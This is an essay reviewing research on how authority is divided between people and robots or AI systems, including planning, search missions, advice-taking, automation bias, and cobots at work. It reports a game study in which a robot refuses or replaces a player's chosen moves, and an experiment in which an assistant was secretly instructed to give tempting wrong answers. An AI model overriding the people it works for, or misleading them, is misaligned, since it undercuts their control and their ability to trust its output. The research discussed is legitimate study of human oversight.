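The robot planned better than anyone else on the team, although it was the least able at doing the jobs. Mandischer and colleagues reason from capability deltas that the member with capacity to spare should divide the work, which would have favoured one of the people here. The experiment supports giving authority over planning to whoever plans best, but it is evidence against judging planning ability by how well someone does the jobs.

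Participants were most eager to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, though Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like partial control best. One participant called planning for three team members a headache. Another, who preferred to keep control, wrote that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others wanted the robot to assign the jobs but a person to be able to override it, for instance if that person was bored or overwhelmed.

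In a second experiment, a human co-leader replaced the robot, fetched kits at the robot's pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same program secretly produced the schedules. Participants felt more strongly that the human co-leader liked, appreciated and understood them, and rated this co-leader as more necessary to the work. Being allowed to assign jobs improved their opinion of the robot more than of the person, but they still valued the person more. People may therefore be glad to let a robot plan their work without thinking of it as much of a colleague.

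Gombolay and colleagues also looked afterwards at how people had shared out the work. Participants who led a team with the robot gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them. With a human co-leader, those who chose only their own jobs took on about 11% less than the co-leader's schedule gave them. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long they will take and overestimate how long others will, especially when the other is a robot. That is possible, but the participants had everybody's measured times in front of them, and they may instead have felt odd about leaving work to a slow machine.

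The participants were students and young professionals who had no reason to fear for their jobs, and each took part for only 90 minutes. A factory worker who had planned the team's work for years might plan it better and might also mind much more if a robot took over.

### Operators and search robots

The Lego teams worked with known times and fixed rules. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied robots exploring unfamiliar ground. They analysed 16 search missions modelled on a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The first four were earlier missions in caves, where the operators had driven the robots by remote control only 3.6% of the time. This made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed an operator at all.

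The other 12 missions were a controlled comparison at a test site in Brisbane. Three or four ground robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, such as ropes, drills and a mannequin that stood for a survivor. In six missions an operator could redirect the robots or drive them. In the other six the operator launched them and then could not intervene. Two expert operators each ran both kinds of mission on three courses, with these results:

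| Course | Operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |

With operator control, the teams found 90 of the 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report that the robots alone found 81, but their lists for the separate missions add up to 79. The difference seems to be two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out.

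Most of the operators' advantage came from a single pair of missions. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots working alone never got properly past it. The operator who watched them thought it would have been enough for a person to drive one robot past a chair and a little further. In three of the six pairs, operator control made no difference to the number of objects found.

The operators drove the robots for about two minutes per mission. They influenced the robots more by assigning tasks and search areas, which occupied the robots 70% of the time. Operators were slower to look at a new find when they were directing robots, taking an average of 1 minute 43 seconds, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch. On one course, the robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner without direction. One operator recalled an earlier cave mission on which operators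 who distrusted the robots had taken control and made them roll over. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less in future.

"Alone" is also slightly misleading, because the robots' detectors raised so many false alarms that an operator had to confirm every find, even in the missions without operator control. Each operator had about 100 hours of experience with these robots, so the missions show what experts can add. A novice who took control more often might well have made the results worse.

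The missions are evidence for keeping a human override even when the robots do the routine work about as well as the operator. The override was useful mainly for handling a rare failure that the robots could not detect. It had little downside because these operators mostly used it sparingly.

### When both sides make mistakes

Sometimes neither party is the more capable one in general. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, created such a case with a computer game. A player steers a robot across a frozen lake, on a grid of eight squares by eight, and has to avoid holes and slippery ice. Player and robot can each check only the neighbouring squares for slippery ice, and each sometimes mistakes slippery ice for safe ice or the reverse. Fog hides parts of the lake from the player. The player can also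 buy a perfectly accurate reading of the neighbouring squares. The team's score is

$$80 - \text{steps} - 10 \times \text{falls} - 2 \times \text{readings bought} + 30 \text{ for reaching the goal}$$

When the player chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, refuse it, or make a different one. In the first study, the robot objected to moves that it expected to lead to danger or a long detour, but gave way if the player insisted. The researchers compared five versions of the robot: one that never objected, and four that either refused moves or replaced them, with or without an explanation.

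All four kinds of intervention improved scores among the 29 players analysed. The robot that replaced players' moves produced the highest scores, but most players liked it least. Their favourite was the robot that refused moves and explained why, although the explanations themselves did not raise scores.

In the Lego experiment, by contrast, the arrangement that gave the best results was also the most popular. The Lego robot made its plan before anyone started work, whereas the robot on the lake cancelled a move that the player had just chosen. The players' dislike fits Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture that people are reluctant to let a machine stop them from doing what they want.

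For their second study, Natarajan and colleagues built a robot that estimates how willing each player is to follow it. It starts with no opinion. In simplified form, if the player has gone along with it $c$ times and resisted $r$ times, its estimate of the chance that the player will go along next time is

$$\frac{c+1}{c+r+2}$$

After three acceptances and one refusal, the estimate is two thirds. Before each move, the robot uses this estimate to simulate how the game might continue, then picks the response it predicts will lead to the best score. With 25 new players, this robot scored higher than one that followed the earlier fixed rule, and 68% of the players liked it best.

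The new robot differed from the old one in how far it planned ahead and how it treated the player. In tests with simulated players, a version that planned ahead but did not model the player did worse, so the estimate of compliance probably helped. The game is very simple, though, and each person played only two rounds with each robot. The study is best seen as a demonstration that a machine can take more or less initiative with different people, and that a fixed rule about who decides can waste information that the person or the machine has.

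### People who take advice from a better machine

In most research on people and AI, the AI gives advice and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

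To compare results as different as accuracy and error rates, Vaccaro and colleagues used a standard measure called Hedges' $g$. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The combinations of people and AI scored higher than people alone ($g$ = 0.64) but lower than the better party alone ($g$ = −0.23). So AI advice usually helped people, but on average the experimenters would have got better results by using only the better party.

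The average covers two kinds of case with very different results. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI was better, putting people in command led to worse results than the AI achieved alone ($g$ = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. The participant pool, the AI's accuracy and the procedure were the same for both.

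| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Letting a person decide, such as an inspector who can override a weld-checking system, helps only if the person is right more often than the AI when they disagree.

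A person who is much worse than the AI overall can still improve the result by rejecting only answers that are probably wrong. The search operator who drove a robot out of a dead end made that kind of correction. With hotel reviews, human decisions lowered accuracy by four percentage points. If people had rejected one answer in five, for example, a loss of that size would mean that the AI was right in 60% of those cases and the person in 40%.

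Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses when people chose between fixed options ($g$ = −0.27). Results improved when people created something, such as a text or an image ($g$ = 0.19), but this gain could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference.

Fügener and colleagues also used their picture-sorting task to test how the AI did when it was in charge and people helped it, which the results above don't show. Delegation improved accuracy only when the system chose which pictures to hand over. Its accuracy then rose from 77.0% to 87.0%, a gain that a company would have lost if it had removed people because the system outperformed them. If the right party had answered every picture that at least one of them could classify, accuracy would have been 89.9%, so the system's simple rule achieved about three-quarters of the possible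 gain. The system did better with almost all of the 146 people it was paired with, and only three lowered its accuracy below 77.0%.

People had some sense of their own limits, but not enough to share out the hard pictures well. In the follow-up experiment, they rated their certainty about each answer from 1 to 4. They were right 43% of the time at the lowest rating and 87% at the highest.

### What has changed with newer AI

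Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and that most people now use. Newer experiments showed early signs of better results. *Confirmation bias* points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found an overall loss across the whole period, but no overall gain or loss among experiments from 2022 and 2023.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also cites a less encouraging 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who gave an AI examples unlike those it had learned from. Teams of people and the AI did no better than the AI alone, even though one might expect people to be most useful with such examples.

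The early improvement has not lasted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI only. AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
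|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination against the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The second row for 2026 also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters measured how well the AI did by itself. This is strange, since AI is now so often the better party. Without that measurement, an experimenter can find that AI helps people but can't tell whether people improve on what the AI would do alone.

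The 2026 analysis covers only published, peer-reviewed experiments, so many of them probably used models that are now out of date. In the small AppSci-Bench comparison, which used the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, people working with the model did not consistently outperform an agent running on it.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI different parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. They later found better results where people and AI did different parts. This is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may differ from the others in other ways. But it fits the Lego and picture experiments, in which the teams did best when a program decided who would do what.

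People may also decide badly because nobody tells them how they are doing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments had neglected ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether they were right. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when people got this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with a gain over the better party alone when people also got feedback, and with a loss when they did not.

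At work, an inspector who overrules a machine and later sees the leak test can learn which of her reasons for overruling it are any good. People who reject advice for an hour in a laboratory can't learn this if they are never told the answers. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much human command worsens results in jobs with quick and reliable feedback. They are a better guide to jobs in which mistakes come to light years later or never.

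### What a team's score leaves out

A company can use results like these to estimate what it loses by letting people decide. Doing so added a few minutes with the Lego kits and four mistakes in every hundred with the hotel reviews. If the mistakes were missed tumours, a defender of human command would need a much stronger reason to accept them. The results also undermine one popular reason for human command, that a person with the last word will catch the machine's errors, because she may introduce more errors than she catches.

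But the score includes only what the experimenters chose to measure. One of the Lego participants preferred to choose jobs because some were more fun than others, even if the work took slightly longer. That choice was a loss by the experimenters' measure but a reasonable trade for the participant, like that of the man with paraplegia who wanted to keep reaching for parts himself.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, two of them disasters, and a person overseeing it makes 30 small mistakes but prevents both disasters. If a small mistake costs £1,000 and a disaster £1 million, the AI's mistakes cost £2,018,000 and the person's £30,000, even though the AI makes fewer. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where people may be worth including if they reduce rare but very serious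 errors, though average accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

Nearly all these experiments varied who made particular decisions. The experimenters always kept the power to change the arrangement itself, so even a large advantage for the machine is no evidence that a company should give up that power.

### Keeping people in charge so that they make an effort

An organisation that cares only about results may still have a reason to leave decisions to a person. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse an organisation that can give a decision either to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices match the organisation's interests more closely, but the employee can find out useful things about the options. This takes effort, and the employee has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide anyway.

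A made-up example, simpler than their model, shows how this can favour the employee. A company has to choose how to repair faulty machines, and the best repair is worth £100. The AI finds it 70% of the time and otherwise finds nothing. An engineer who investigates finds a good repair 80% of the time, but she tends to choose repairs she enjoys, so her choices are worth only £90 on average. When she finds nothing, she uses the AI's answer if it has one.

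If the AI is in charge, the engineer does not bother to investigate, and the company gets an average of £70. If she is in charge, she investigates, and it gets

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 100 = 86$$

The company earns £16 more per repair by leaving the decision to a person whose choices suit it less well than the AI's. If the AI's success rate is $q$ and she keeps investigating, the company gets $72 + 20q$ with her in charge and $100q$ with the AI in charge, so the AI becomes the better choice once $q$ exceeds 90%.

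A better AI can make the result worse. Suppose the engineer stops investigating when the AI's success rate reaches 80%, because its answers are usually good enough. The company then gets £80, less than it got with the weaker AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), in an account of the research, compares this risk to falling asleep at the wheel. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation that wants its employee's effort may therefore invest less in making the AI reliable, or may adopt a biased AI. In the example, an AI that favoured repairs the engineer disliked would give her a reason to keep looking for her own.

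This is a theoretical result, and it depends on how people respond to being in charge. Some employees investigate carefully no matter who decides, out of pride or because they would be ashamed of a bad repair. Others would approve the AI's answer without reading it even if they had full authority. If the company could tell which findings were useful, it could also pay the engineer for those and let the AI decide.

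The argument also gives the engineer a rather insecure position. She is in charge because the company needs her to look for things the AI misses, and that reason would disappear if the AI missed almost nothing. A welder who wanted a say over her work for its own sake would need a different argument. The company would also have to do more than announce that the engineer decides. If managers overruled her whenever she disagreed with the AI, she would soon stop investigating, just as she would if the AI were officially in charge.

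## Formal command and real influence

An engineer may have little say over repairs even if nobody ever overrules her. If she usually can't tell whether the AI's proposed repair is good, she will approve almost everything it proposes. One could therefore object that a machine with more expertise than the person in charge can't be a subordinate. Its lower rank means nothing, on this view, because the machine in effect makes the decisions and the person only signs them.

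The problem is older than AI. The sociologist Max Weber described officials who owned none of the resources they administered but still had considerable control over them. Aghion and Tirole built an economic model of this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than the boss.

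### A boss who usually says yes

A boss and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike until someone investigates. Each of them finds out either everything about the projects or nothing. Some projects would do so much harm that a boss who knows nothing would rather do nothing than choose at random. But she will accept her subordinate's favourite, because on average it is good for her too. Three quantities matter:

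- $E$, the probability that the boss finds out about the projects
- $e$, the probability that the subordinate does
- $a$, the probability that they prefer the same project

The last is a probability only in the simplest version, in which just two projects are worth considering and the boss gains nothing from the one she doesn't prefer. More generally, $a$ is the fraction of her best possible profit, $B$, that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, her expected profit is

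$$\text{if the boss has the right to decide:}\quad EB + (1-E)\,e\,a\,B$$

$$\text{if the subordinate has it:}\quad e\,a\,B + (1-e)\,E\,B$$

The last term is there because a subordinate who knows nothing will take the boss's suggestion, if she has one.

Suppose the boss is a production manager and the subordinate is an AI planning system, with the invented values $E = 0.2$, $e = 0.9$, $a = 0.8$ and $B = 1$.

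| Who knows the options | Share of cases | Whose choice prevails if the manager has the right to decide | Whose choice prevails if the system has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18% | The manager's | The system's |
| Only the manager | 2% | The manager's | The manager's |
| Only the system | 72% | The system's | The system's |
| Neither | 8% | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

The system in effect decides 72% of cases, although the manager has formal authority over all of them. She still does slightly better by keeping that authority, with an expected profit of 0.776 against 0.74. The difference comes entirely from cases in which both know the options and disagree:

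$$E\,e\,(1-a)\,B = 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.036$$

The objection is therefore correct about who usually decides, but it wrongly treats the manager's authority to decide as worthless. In this example, that authority changes the outcome in between 3% and 4% of cases. It would change nothing if the system always preferred what the manager preferred.

A machine's choices can conflict with its manager's even if it has no interests of its own, because its assigned objective may differ from hers. A system built to maximise weekly output would make different choices from a manager who also wanted to protect her staff from back injuries.

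Even a boss who knows nothing about the projects she must choose between can sometimes use her formal authority. Suppose one of them would cause her a loss, and her subordinate can prove which ones would not. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can refuse to approve any project until she has seen the proof. She needs much less knowledge to ask for that proof than to choose the right project herself.

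### What the example takes for granted

The comparison holds $E$ and $e$ fixed, but both depend on effort. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that a subordinate has more reason to investigate if the boss can't overrule him. In the example, if that incentive raised $e$ from 0.9 to above 0.96 while $E$ stayed the same, the boss would do better to let the subordinate decide.

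An ambitious employee may lose motivation when a manager rejects their plans, but a planning system doesn't. At most, its developers might work less hard on a product that managers ignored. So the main reason for handing authority to a knowledgeable subordinate largely disappears when the subordinate is a machine. Athey and colleagues' argument about the engineer favours human authority for a related reason, since only the person's effort depends on who decides.

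The boss's own effort is a bigger problem. If she finds out about the options she gets $B$, and if she doesn't she can expect $eaB$, so her gain from finding out is

$$(1 - ea)\,B$$

In the example the gain is 0.28. If the company buys a better system, with $e$ at 0.99 and $a$ at 0.95, the gain falls to about 0.06. If the manager cuts back her investigations in proportion, $E$ falls from 0.2 to about 0.04, and the system in effect decides 95% of cases. Her job description is the same and her results are better, but she has less real authority because she sensibly investigates less when the system is better.

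Finally, the boss in the model overrules her subordinate only when she knows better, but real managers sometimes wrongly think they do. Suppose the system proposes a plan when the manager doesn't know the options, and she sometimes replaces it with a worthless one of her own. If she does this more than one time in 16, she loses more than the 0.036 she gained by keeping the right to decide.

Aghion and Tirole also list having too many subordinates among the conditions that reduce a boss's real authority. They show that a company can benefit from overloading its managers somewhat, because employees who expect less interference show more initiative. Robots don't respond this way, so a company that puts one person in charge of 40 robots may save on wages, but it can't justify the arrangement by expecting more initiative from them.

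Another condition is urgency, since a boss with little time can make only a quick check. A third is the cost of reversing a decision. If a machine starts a production run and cancelling it would cost £500, the manager will let the run finish if it is less than £500 worse than the one she would have chosen.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust an automated system too much, either by following its bad advice or by missing a problem it didn't flag. A column in The Straits Times describes drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. All these people could have overruled the machine. However, these examples are striking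 but atypical, and are little evidence of how often people make such mistakes in ordinary work.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a broader tendency to adopt an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". Someone who does this has stopped reasoning about the problem, unlike someone who uses a calculator for one step of it.

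In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people solved seven puzzles, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost £1.10, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People with the assistant could consult it as much or as little as they liked, and they typed in the final answers themselves.

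| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. People with access to it were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

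The 80% figure probably overstates how much participants deferred to the assistant. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

People with access to the assistant also did better on average than those who worked alone, getting about 51% of the puzzles right when about half of the assistant's answers were correct. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. But a person who is supposed to be in command of a machine has to notice when it goes wrong, and the participants mostly didn't.

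In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that people under such pressure would approve more often without question, but this didn't happen. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Consulting the assistant used up some of the 30 seconds, so the experiment may be a poor test of urgency in jobs where the machine's recommendation is already on the screen.

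Some people in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Because they got both money and feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped more.

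Even these people got only 46% of puzzles right when the assistant misled them, compared with 64% of the puzzles they had to solve without it. Participants were about equally confident regardless of whether the assistant had been right. The boss in the economic model always knows whether she is well informed, but a real boss may feel well informed because she has just read a fluent explanation, and then nothing prompts her to check it.

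Solving seven puzzles is very different from doing a job. A welder who has made thousands of welds has much more experience to draw on than someone seeing a trick question for the first time. But she may lose that advantage if she keeps deferring to a machine. Shaw and Nave cite research which found that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies could become worse at diagnosis without it.

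### Workers who look after the cobot

Cobots can weaken a worker's skill in a simpler way, by taking over the task that kept her in practice. Interviews in 2019 at 15 Danish companies, which had 28 cobots between them, show how this happens. Nearly all the cobots were arms made by Universal Robots. No company had a person and a cobot working on the same task at the same time. The cobot did as much of a task as was technically possible, and people did the rest.

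The work left to people was often looking after the cobot. Workers who had operated machines now filled its feed trays, removed finished parts and watched for faults. Some accepted this reluctantly. One welder told his managers he would leave if he had to work with a cobot, and an employee elsewhere said welding tubes carried more prestige than minding a robot. Technicians who learned to program the cobots could improve their careers, but managers generally wanted to reduce the operators' part in production.

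A worker who fills a cobot's feed tray and can stop the machine has formal authority over it. Tending it doesn't make her its subordinate, just as a groom feeds and cleans a horse without taking orders from it. But the cobot's cycle now determines when she has to act, and she has very little to decide. She also gets less practice at the work she is meant to supervise.

The Danish companies often discovered how much their operators knew only when they tried to automate the work. A programmer could not get a cobot to grind glass plates properly until the operator had taught her to do it by hand. Another company tried to have a cobot hold steel parts in a bending machine but gave up after six months, partly because the operator had been unknowingly giving each part a tiny jiggle that made the bend more precise. His knowledge still gave him some real influence, but once such a movement has been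 programmed into a cobot, the company no longer depends on the operator for it.

Managers commonly introduce collaborative robots with the promise that the machines will assist workers and make their jobs more interesting. If a company then uses what it has learned from its workers to replace them, it harms them both by taking their jobs and by deceiving them. It also deceives workers who keep their jobs if it promised them more skilled work but assigned them to mind a machine.

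This argument holds even if managers didn't plan the replacement from the start. Many don't know how far the automation will go, since getting a cobot to work can take years of trial and error. Dismissal isn't inevitable either, and the British aerospace company apparently made none of its welders redundant. But a manager who doesn't know what will happen can still tell workers that before asking them to share their skills.

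### An apprentice or an electric drill

Baxter, a robot that the American company Rethink Robotics launched in 2012, made the transfer of skill unusually direct. It had two arms and a screen that displayed a face. To teach it a task, a worker moved its arms through the required positions and pressed a button. Its developers reported that a factory could unpack the robot, train it and have it running in less than an hour, and that users thought of it as a tireless apprentice.

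Calling Baxter an apprentice flatters the worker by making her the master of a craft. The word described their ranks accurately, because the worker gave the instructions and Baxter carried them out, but it was misleading about the worker's prospects. A human apprentice may also replace the master one day, but usually after years of learning, and both of them know it from the beginning. Baxter could record in minutes the movements it needed to take over a task, without a programmer to translate them. Making such a robot easier for a worker to command therefore also makes it easier for her employer to do without her.

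Rodney Brooks, who founded Rethink, told MIT News in 2013 that he saw Baxter as a tool, like an electric drill, that made factory workers more productive. He said people were still better at quality assurance and small assembly. The drill comparison doesn't suggest a personal relationship, but it leaves out the feature that worried critics, which was that workers could teach Baxter to do their jobs.

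Baxter probably replaced few people. The springs in its joints made it safer to work beside but also less precise, and its maker, Rethink, closed in 2018. Baxter's history is better evidence of how companies describe subordinate machines than of how such machines affect employment.

### Is the power to refuse enough?

*Engineering Dignity* (2026) proposes conditions that a robot should meet to respect the dignity of the people who work with it. The robot must leave them "a real capacity to refuse, override, reinterpret and be heard". It must not deceive them about what it is, pretend to have feelings, or treat them as predictable inputs. The paper also says that people who only approve a machine's recommendations may keep their authority while losing much of their agency.

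The paper turns these conditions into four design principles. While working, people should be able to understand what the robot is doing and why. They should be able to stop or question it without penalty. It should be clear that any emotions the robot displays are simulated. Its autonomy should be adjustable, with a default that diminishes people as little as safe and effective work allows.

One of its examples is a cobot that shares an assembly bench with a worker and meets every safety standard. Under pressure to produce more, the installer lets the cobot set the pace while the worker fills the gaps. She can pause it, but she stops doing so because she believes pauses will count against her. The proposed remedy is a written promise from managers not to judge individuals by how often they override the cobot. This is a good proposal because it addresses a reason people don't use a power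 they officially have.

Another example is a financial analyst whose AI system is so much better at analysis that she feels she couldn't professionally defend disagreeing with it. The paper recommends that the system show its assumptions and alternative interpretations, and that the analyst be able to challenge or delay a recommendation without harming her reputation.

These measures would give people more real control, but Shaw and Nave's experiments give reason to doubt that they are enough. Participants could refuse or override any answer without penalty. When they asked for an answer and it was wrong, they still accepted it four times out of five. The power to reject an answer did not help people who were unable or unwilling to check it. Similarly, a worker may understand exactly what a robot is about to do without knowing whether it is a mistake.

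*Engineering Dignity* suggests tracking the "override ratio", the number of times workers halt a robot divided by the number of actions it starts. It expects this ratio to fall before managers notice that workers have lost practical authority. But the ratio also falls when the robot improves. Suppose a cobot makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 actions and the worker stops 50 of them, so that the ratio is 5%. It could fall to 1% in two very different ways:

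| What changes | Mistakes | Mistakes stopped | Override ratio | Share of mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cobot improves | 20 | 10 | 1% | 50% |
| The worker stops checking | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |

A company could tell these apart by occasionally introducing a harmless error and recording whether the worker catches it, much as Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers. According to the paper, nobody has tested its framework and people could game the override ratio, which auditors should read alongside other measures.

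A worker can also meet all four conditions without being in command. She may be allowed to pause the cobot as often as she likes but not to change the rhythm that makes her want to pause it. Speaking up helps her only if whoever can change the rhythm listens.

A manager can still be in real command without intervening often. The production manager in the invented example changes the outcome in fewer than one case in 25, yet she could be fully in command. To be in command, she needs a good chance of learning about an important mistake in time, from something other than the system's own account, and the power and willingness to act on what she learns. The dignity conditions mostly protect her power to act and do less to ensure that she learns anything she could act on.

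A supervisor can easily check some of a machine's work, such as welds that go through a leak test. Where no such test exists, she has to rely on her own judgement, and the company has to pay to maintain it. The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time for this reason. A factory could have its welders make some of the components themselves, though a few more would fail the leak test.

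A company that won't pay for either could still let the machine make the decisions within limits that managers set. But it shouldn't then say that the operator decides, because she would get the blame for choices she had no means of judging. Aghion and Tirole mention a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of real as well as formal authority. On that view, the managers who gave one operator 40 robots to oversee would be more liable than she would.

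## How people respond to machines as subordinates, peers and bosses

A company can change a robot's rank without changing the machine or its duties, by telling the welder who works beside it that it is now her assistant, colleague or supervisor. Researchers have used such labels to study how rank alone affects the way people treat a machine. More recently, a few businesses have put an AI system in charge of real employees.

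Both kinds of evidence are mainly about what people accept, which is a poor guide to what is justified, because people may resent a supervisor who has the right to direct them or willingly obey someone who doesn't.

### Five sources of power

Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024), in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed research on robots using a classification that the social psychologists French and Raven devised for people. It lists five sources of power, meaning the capacity to influence someone:

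- legitimate power, from a position that others accept, such as foreman
- reward power, from control over things that others want
- coercive power, from the ability to punish
- expert power, from skill, knowledge or experience
- referent power, from being liked or admired

A welding robot that outperforms its operator arguably has expert power. Calling it a supervisor adds at most legitimate power, and only if the operator takes the title seriously. The classification therefore separates expert power from legitimate power, while the claim that "authority should follow ability" combines them.

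Most robots in the studies Hou and colleagues reviewed had low-power roles, such as assistant or student, though some were teachers, coaches or evacuation guides. Hou and colleagues also note that people who operate a robot often control its behaviour completely, a degree of power people hardly ever have over each other.

### A partner called Chip

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Hinds, Roberts and Jones varied a partner's rank and appearance in the same experiment. Each of 292 students worked for about 20 minutes in an imaginary parts depot with a partner called Chip. The student read an item from a list, Chip named the cabinet and drawer, and the student put the parts into a bin on Chip's tray.

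Each student saw Chip in one of three forms: a man, a wheeled robot with a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, or the same robot in an angular silver casing. The written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. Combining the three forms with the three ranks made nine groups of 32 or 33 students.

A man in the next room steered the robot by remote control and spoke through it. He also played the human Chip. He used the same script throughout and did not know which rank the instructions had given him.

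The researchers built five problems into the task, such as a drawer that held too few parts of the right colour. They scored students' reliance on Chip by counting, from video recordings, how often students failed to consult Chip about a problem when Chip had better information. Every student then received the same marks for the four bins, from 72% to 100%, so that each pair seemed to have had some success and some failure. Finally, the students answered a questionnaire about how responsible they felt for the task and how much credit and blame Chip deserved.

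Students relied slightly more on the man than on the robots (4.73 against 4.50 on a five-point scale). The robot's rank made no reliable difference to reliance or to felt responsibility, but it did affect credit and blame. The averages for the two robots together were:

| Robot's rank | Reliance (1–5) | Student's felt responsibility (1–7) | Credit to robot (1–7) | Blame on robot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
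| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

Students gave a robot supervisor less credit for successes and more blame for mistakes than they gave other robots that had done the same things. Hinds and colleagues had expected the supervisor to get more credit, and they compare the result to the *Dilbert* comic strip, in which the boss is useless and everything is his fault. Students also blamed the man somewhat more when he was the supervisor (3.50, against 3.20 as a subordinate and 3.12 as a peer), so the effect may partly reflect how people judge bosses in general.

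Even when Chip was called the supervisor, the student held the list and set the pace, while Chip waited for the next item and said where to find it. Hinds and colleagues suggest that people may react badly to a supervisor, human or robot, who lacks the skills or authority to match the title, and that they might respond differently to a partner who knew much more than they did. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the title alone and doesn't test a supervisor that clearly outperforms its staff. Reliance was also very close to the top of the scale in every group, so a higher rank could hardly have raised it.

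The robot's appearance affected how responsible students felt. Their ratings averaged 4.64 with the human-like robot, which wore a baseball cap, and 5.02 with the machine-like silver one. The highest average, 5.24, came from students whose silver robot was their subordinate. Hinds and colleagues suggest using machine-like robots for jobs in which workers should feel fully responsible, and human-like ones for jobs in which people have to delegate a lot. A human-like robot may make its operator feel less responsible for mistakes, but it doesn't change who is accountable for them.

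Hiding the operator made the comparison fairer, because the man and the two robots all had the same knowledge and conversational ability. It also let the robots converse better than any robot of 2004 could have on its own. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected that it was not autonomous, but leaving them out did not change the pattern of results. A study like this can show how people treat a machine that they believe is acting by itself, but not how well a machine would do the job, since a person was doing it.

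### More persuasive as a peer

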